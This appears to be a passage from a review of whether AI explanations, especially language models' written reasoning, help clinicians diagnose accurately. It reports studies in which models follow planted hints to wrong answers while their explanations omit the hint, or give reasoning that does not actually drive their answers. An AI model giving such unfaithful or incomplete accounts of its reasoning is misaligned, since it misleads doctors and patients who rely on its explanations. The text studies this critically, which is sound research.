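The evidence on wrong outputs is limited but fairly consistent. Several of the studies with mixed results found that explanations raised clinicians' accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The same may have happened to the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study. In another study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time whatever explanation they saw, including SHAP. That study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show what caused this heavy reliance on the AI.

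Both studies with positive results for safety used something other than a picture of what had influenced the output. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases to compare with the patient's, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for a diagnosis next to evidence against it, which the usual Grad-CAM display leaves out. The reviewers think such methods work because they make clinicians compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted region.

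The idea is promising, but the evidence for it comes from only 26 clinicians, and the Johns Hopkins experiment is a reason for caution. That experiment also used typical examples that invited comparison. Physicians diagnosed less accurately with the examples than with boxes when the AI was right, and they did not do significantly better when it was wrong. An example of the suggested diagnosis may just give physicians another reason to accept it, whereas the more successful design also showed evidence against it.

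None of the 51 studies measured patient outcomes, and none followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust explanations or stopped looking at them.

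## Whether written explanations from language models escape the critique

A doctor who sees a heatmap over the lower left lung still has to guess which feature mattered. In 2023, Holm suggested adding text that names the features, which would narrow the interpretability gap. Language models now write such text by default. For a patient with a cough, a model might answer "pneumonia" and add that the radiograph shows consolidation in the left lower lobe and that the white cell count is high.

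Text like this seems to answer the critics' first objection, because the doctor no longer has to supply the word "consolidation". It can also weaken their objection about causes, since the text could state that an insulin prescription raises the predicted risk of kidney disease only because it indicates diabetes. Their other two objections still apply, because a well-written case for pneumonia doesn't show that the patient has it, and the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If it doesn't, "consolidation" is still a guess, and the doctor is less likely to notice because she didn't make it herself.

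### Reasons written before the answer and after it

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out its steps and then gives an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets this out formally. Given a question $x$, the model $M$ generates the reasoning $c$, and then generates the answer $y$ from the question and the reasoning together:

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

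For a rationale $r$ written afterwards, the order reverses:

$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad r \sim M(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it, so it is a post-hoc explanation, just as a heatmap is. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it but doesn't have to, because the question is still part of the input and may be enough to determine the answer whatever the reasoning contains. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that many products hide this reasoning from users and show them a summary instead, sometimes written by a smaller model.

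In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that 14 models wrote for medical exam questions affected their answers. They deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and had the models continue from the damaged text. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and did about as well. The researchers call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't drive the answer, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer.

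In another test they edited the questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 73 per cent of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. Most of these models were fairly small, so the figure may not hold for the strongest ones.

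Explanations from larger models can also mislead, by omitting what influenced the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. When a hint naming a wrong option was added, the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. In a clinic, the hint might be a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis. The doctor would then read a medical argument for that diagnosis without learning that the letter had prompted it.

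The title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* states the opposing view, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An incomplete account is not always false, but here it omits what the doctor most needs to know. The problem may also vary by model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though only on one type of hint.

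### Deleting the findings that a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested the individual reasons models give. The researchers put 150 MedQA questions, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, to six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, a version of DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model wrote its reasoning, listed the clinical concepts behind its answer and chose an option. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as a cause if the answer changed.

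In the researchers' worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome. The answer changed when they deleted the heart defect from the case description but not when they deleted the jaw and palate findings, so they counted those findings as unused.

Over all six models, only 23.3 per cent of cited concepts passed this test. The rate varied with the type of concept.

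| Type of concept | Share whose deletion changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | 19.2% |
| Pathology | 21.2% |
| Diagnostic concepts | 26.1% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
| Anatomy | 31.8% |

For symptoms, that is about 30 of 156 concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that doctors should be wary of explanations that rely mainly on symptoms. They also found the models' reasons unstable. On average, two models chose the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9 per cent. Even when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by no more than about 13 per cent. Different wording may explain some of this, but a doctor who asked twice could easily receive two different justifications for one diagnosis.

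### Several findings, one diagnosis

The deletion test can miss real causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gives the example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

Medical cases often have this structure. For example, a model might give fever, cough and crackling breath sounds two points each, and output "pneumonia" if the total is at least three.

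| Findings deleted | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Pneumonia |
| Any one | 4 | Pneumonia |
| Any two | 2 | Something else |

The model relies only on these three findings, yet deleting them one at a time would give it a score of zero out of three. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort their results and recommend deleting several concepts together. Testing every combination of five concepts would take 31 deletions per question instead of five.

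Redundancy could also explain their most surprising result. Of the cited concepts, 21.2 per cent passed the test when the models were right, compared with 39.8 per cent when they were wrong. MiniMax's rate was 3.5 per cent on easy questions and 38.2 per cent on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models answer easy questions by shortcuts and make up the reasons afterwards. But a question is often easy because several findings point to the same diagnosis, in which case deleting any one of them should not change the answer.

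Xu, Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that this is common in exam questions. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of their edited questions and judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5 per cent. The edits didn't target findings that a model had cited, so this figure can't be used to correct the 19.2 per cent, but it shows that a model can be right to keep its answer after losing or misreading a detail.

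The test can also overcount causes. Depending on the model, between 4 and 27 per cent of answers differed from the model's usual answer even when the question was unchanged. Some of the changes after a deletion may therefore be due to chance, and Bolla and colleagues did not test the effect of deleting an irrelevant phrase. In the worked example, they also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cause, although it is a conclusion rather than one of the baby's listed features, so it is unclear what they deleted. The 19.2 per cent is best read as the share of cited symptoms that were individually necessary for the answer, and the share that influenced it could well be higher.

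A finer test measures how strongly the model prefers its answer. In the example with three findings, deleting the fever leaves the output unchanged but reduces the model's margin over the cut-off from 3 points to 1. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) uses a similar margin. In one case, a patient had a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Deleting the phrase that named the disease sharply reduced the model's preference for that diagnosis. A doctor would accept family history as a relevant reason without suspecting that the model relied so heavily on the name alone.

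Redundancy does not justify leaving an influential fact out of an explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a psychiatric question in which Claude recommended talking therapy, but switched to inpatient treatment when the researchers removed the information that the patient was alert and oriented. Yet Claude's explanations often cited other facts that affected the answer much less.

All these tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had altered a model's internal representations to compare its computation with its written explanation.

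A written explanation can describe a calculation accurately if developers build the calculation around the terms the explanation uses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) presents a system that looks for a set of recognised signs and outputs "melanoma" if it detects at least two. The system's explanation lists the signs it detected, so it describes the last step accurately, although how the network detects each sign remains opaque. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants diagnosed significantly more accurately with explanations of this kind than with predictions alone. This result is stronger support for interpretable design than for the free text of a language model.

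### What people do with written reasons

The largest experiment on written explanations tested both the public and physicians. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, each with an AI prediction. Ten of the predictions were right and two were wrong. Some people also saw an explanation. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model, but the predictions came from a different network, so the explanations could not have been that network's own reasons. The table shows how the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

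| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. With ten right predictions in 12, the net gain was about 3 points, but there would be a net loss if the AI were wrong more than about 42 per cent of the time. The text made people follow the AI more and apparently did little to help them judge whether it was right. When the network called one harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a recognised warning sign. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how doctors may then have to make the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the wrong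 one.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions barely affected their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a news report on the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* that August, describes trained clinicians as much more resistant to persuasion. That is probably true, but the accuracy measure overstates their resistance. Without AI, the physicians named the right disease first only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would have been persuaded without any drop in accuracy.

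A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the value of experience. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written reasons than without AI. But their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. When the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points with written reasons, more than with any other format.

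Defenders of written explanations can point to a more favourable result from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

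Part of the gain may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it didn't, and one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though that also removed cases where the help mattered most.

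When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6 per cent with the short output. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format came with a faulty explanation, yet radiologists given that format caught no more errors than those given the short output. These figures don't show that the gain came from radiologists spotting errors in the reasoning, as Spitzer and colleagues claim.

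*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* proposes that people defer to a language model's written explanations if the model seems able to exercise judgement and they believe it knows more than they do. Phrases like "first I identify" and "upon reconsidering" give the impression of judgement because they resemble a person thinking. The paper recommends actively discouraging the practice of asking models to give users reasons.

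This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the evidence only partly fits it. In the dermatology study, laypeople were swayed most, and they had the most reason to think the AI knew more than they did. But the radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, a format that looks less like a train of thought. They accepted the wrong first diagnosis on that list in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

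### Checking a reason on its merits

The best defence of written reasons doesn't require them to be faithful. A doctor can check a written claim about her patient as she would check a colleague's, whatever process produced it. If the text gives a blood oxygen of 88 per cent or cites a guideline, she can open the record or read the guideline. Her decision then rests on those sources rather than the model. Xu, Gao and colleagues accept that even decorative reasoning may help a reader in this way.

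A doctor can check only what a written explanation contains. It might correctly list a cough, a fever and a white patch on the chest X-ray, but omit the swollen calf that suggests a blood clot has travelled to the lung. She could confirm every sentence and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Checking also helps only if she does it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which fewer than 1 per cent of people shown an AI summary by Google clicked through to its source. Doctors are presumably more careful than these users, but they have less time to check.

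Checking a reason is worthwhile when it takes less work than starting afresh, which depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs and the software warns that two of them, clarithromycin and simvastatin, are dangerous together. A doctor might have to consider all 45 possible pairs to find this unaided, but can confirm it by looking up one. If the software instead reports no dangerous combinations, the doctor has to go through all 45 pairs to be sure. A reason is easy to check when it points to something specific that settles the matter by itself, such as a drug interaction, a mistyped result or a lump at a stated position.

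"The most likely diagnosis is pneumonia" also means that every alternative is less likely. To confirm it, the doctor has to consider a clot, heart failure and whatever else could explain the symptoms, which is most of the work of diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors to find cancers and polyps but not, so far, to reason through complex cases. He cites a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on such cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. He presents his explanation as a hypothesis because the trial didn't measure how the physicians checked the answers. In another trial he describes, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those given deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice.

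Software can make each check quicker by linking every claim to the line in the record or guideline that supports it, but a doctor still has to look for what the text omits. A doctor who has already made her own diagnosis has done that part, and needs to check only the points where the text differs from her conclusions. She saves no time this way, but she may catch a finding she had overlooked.
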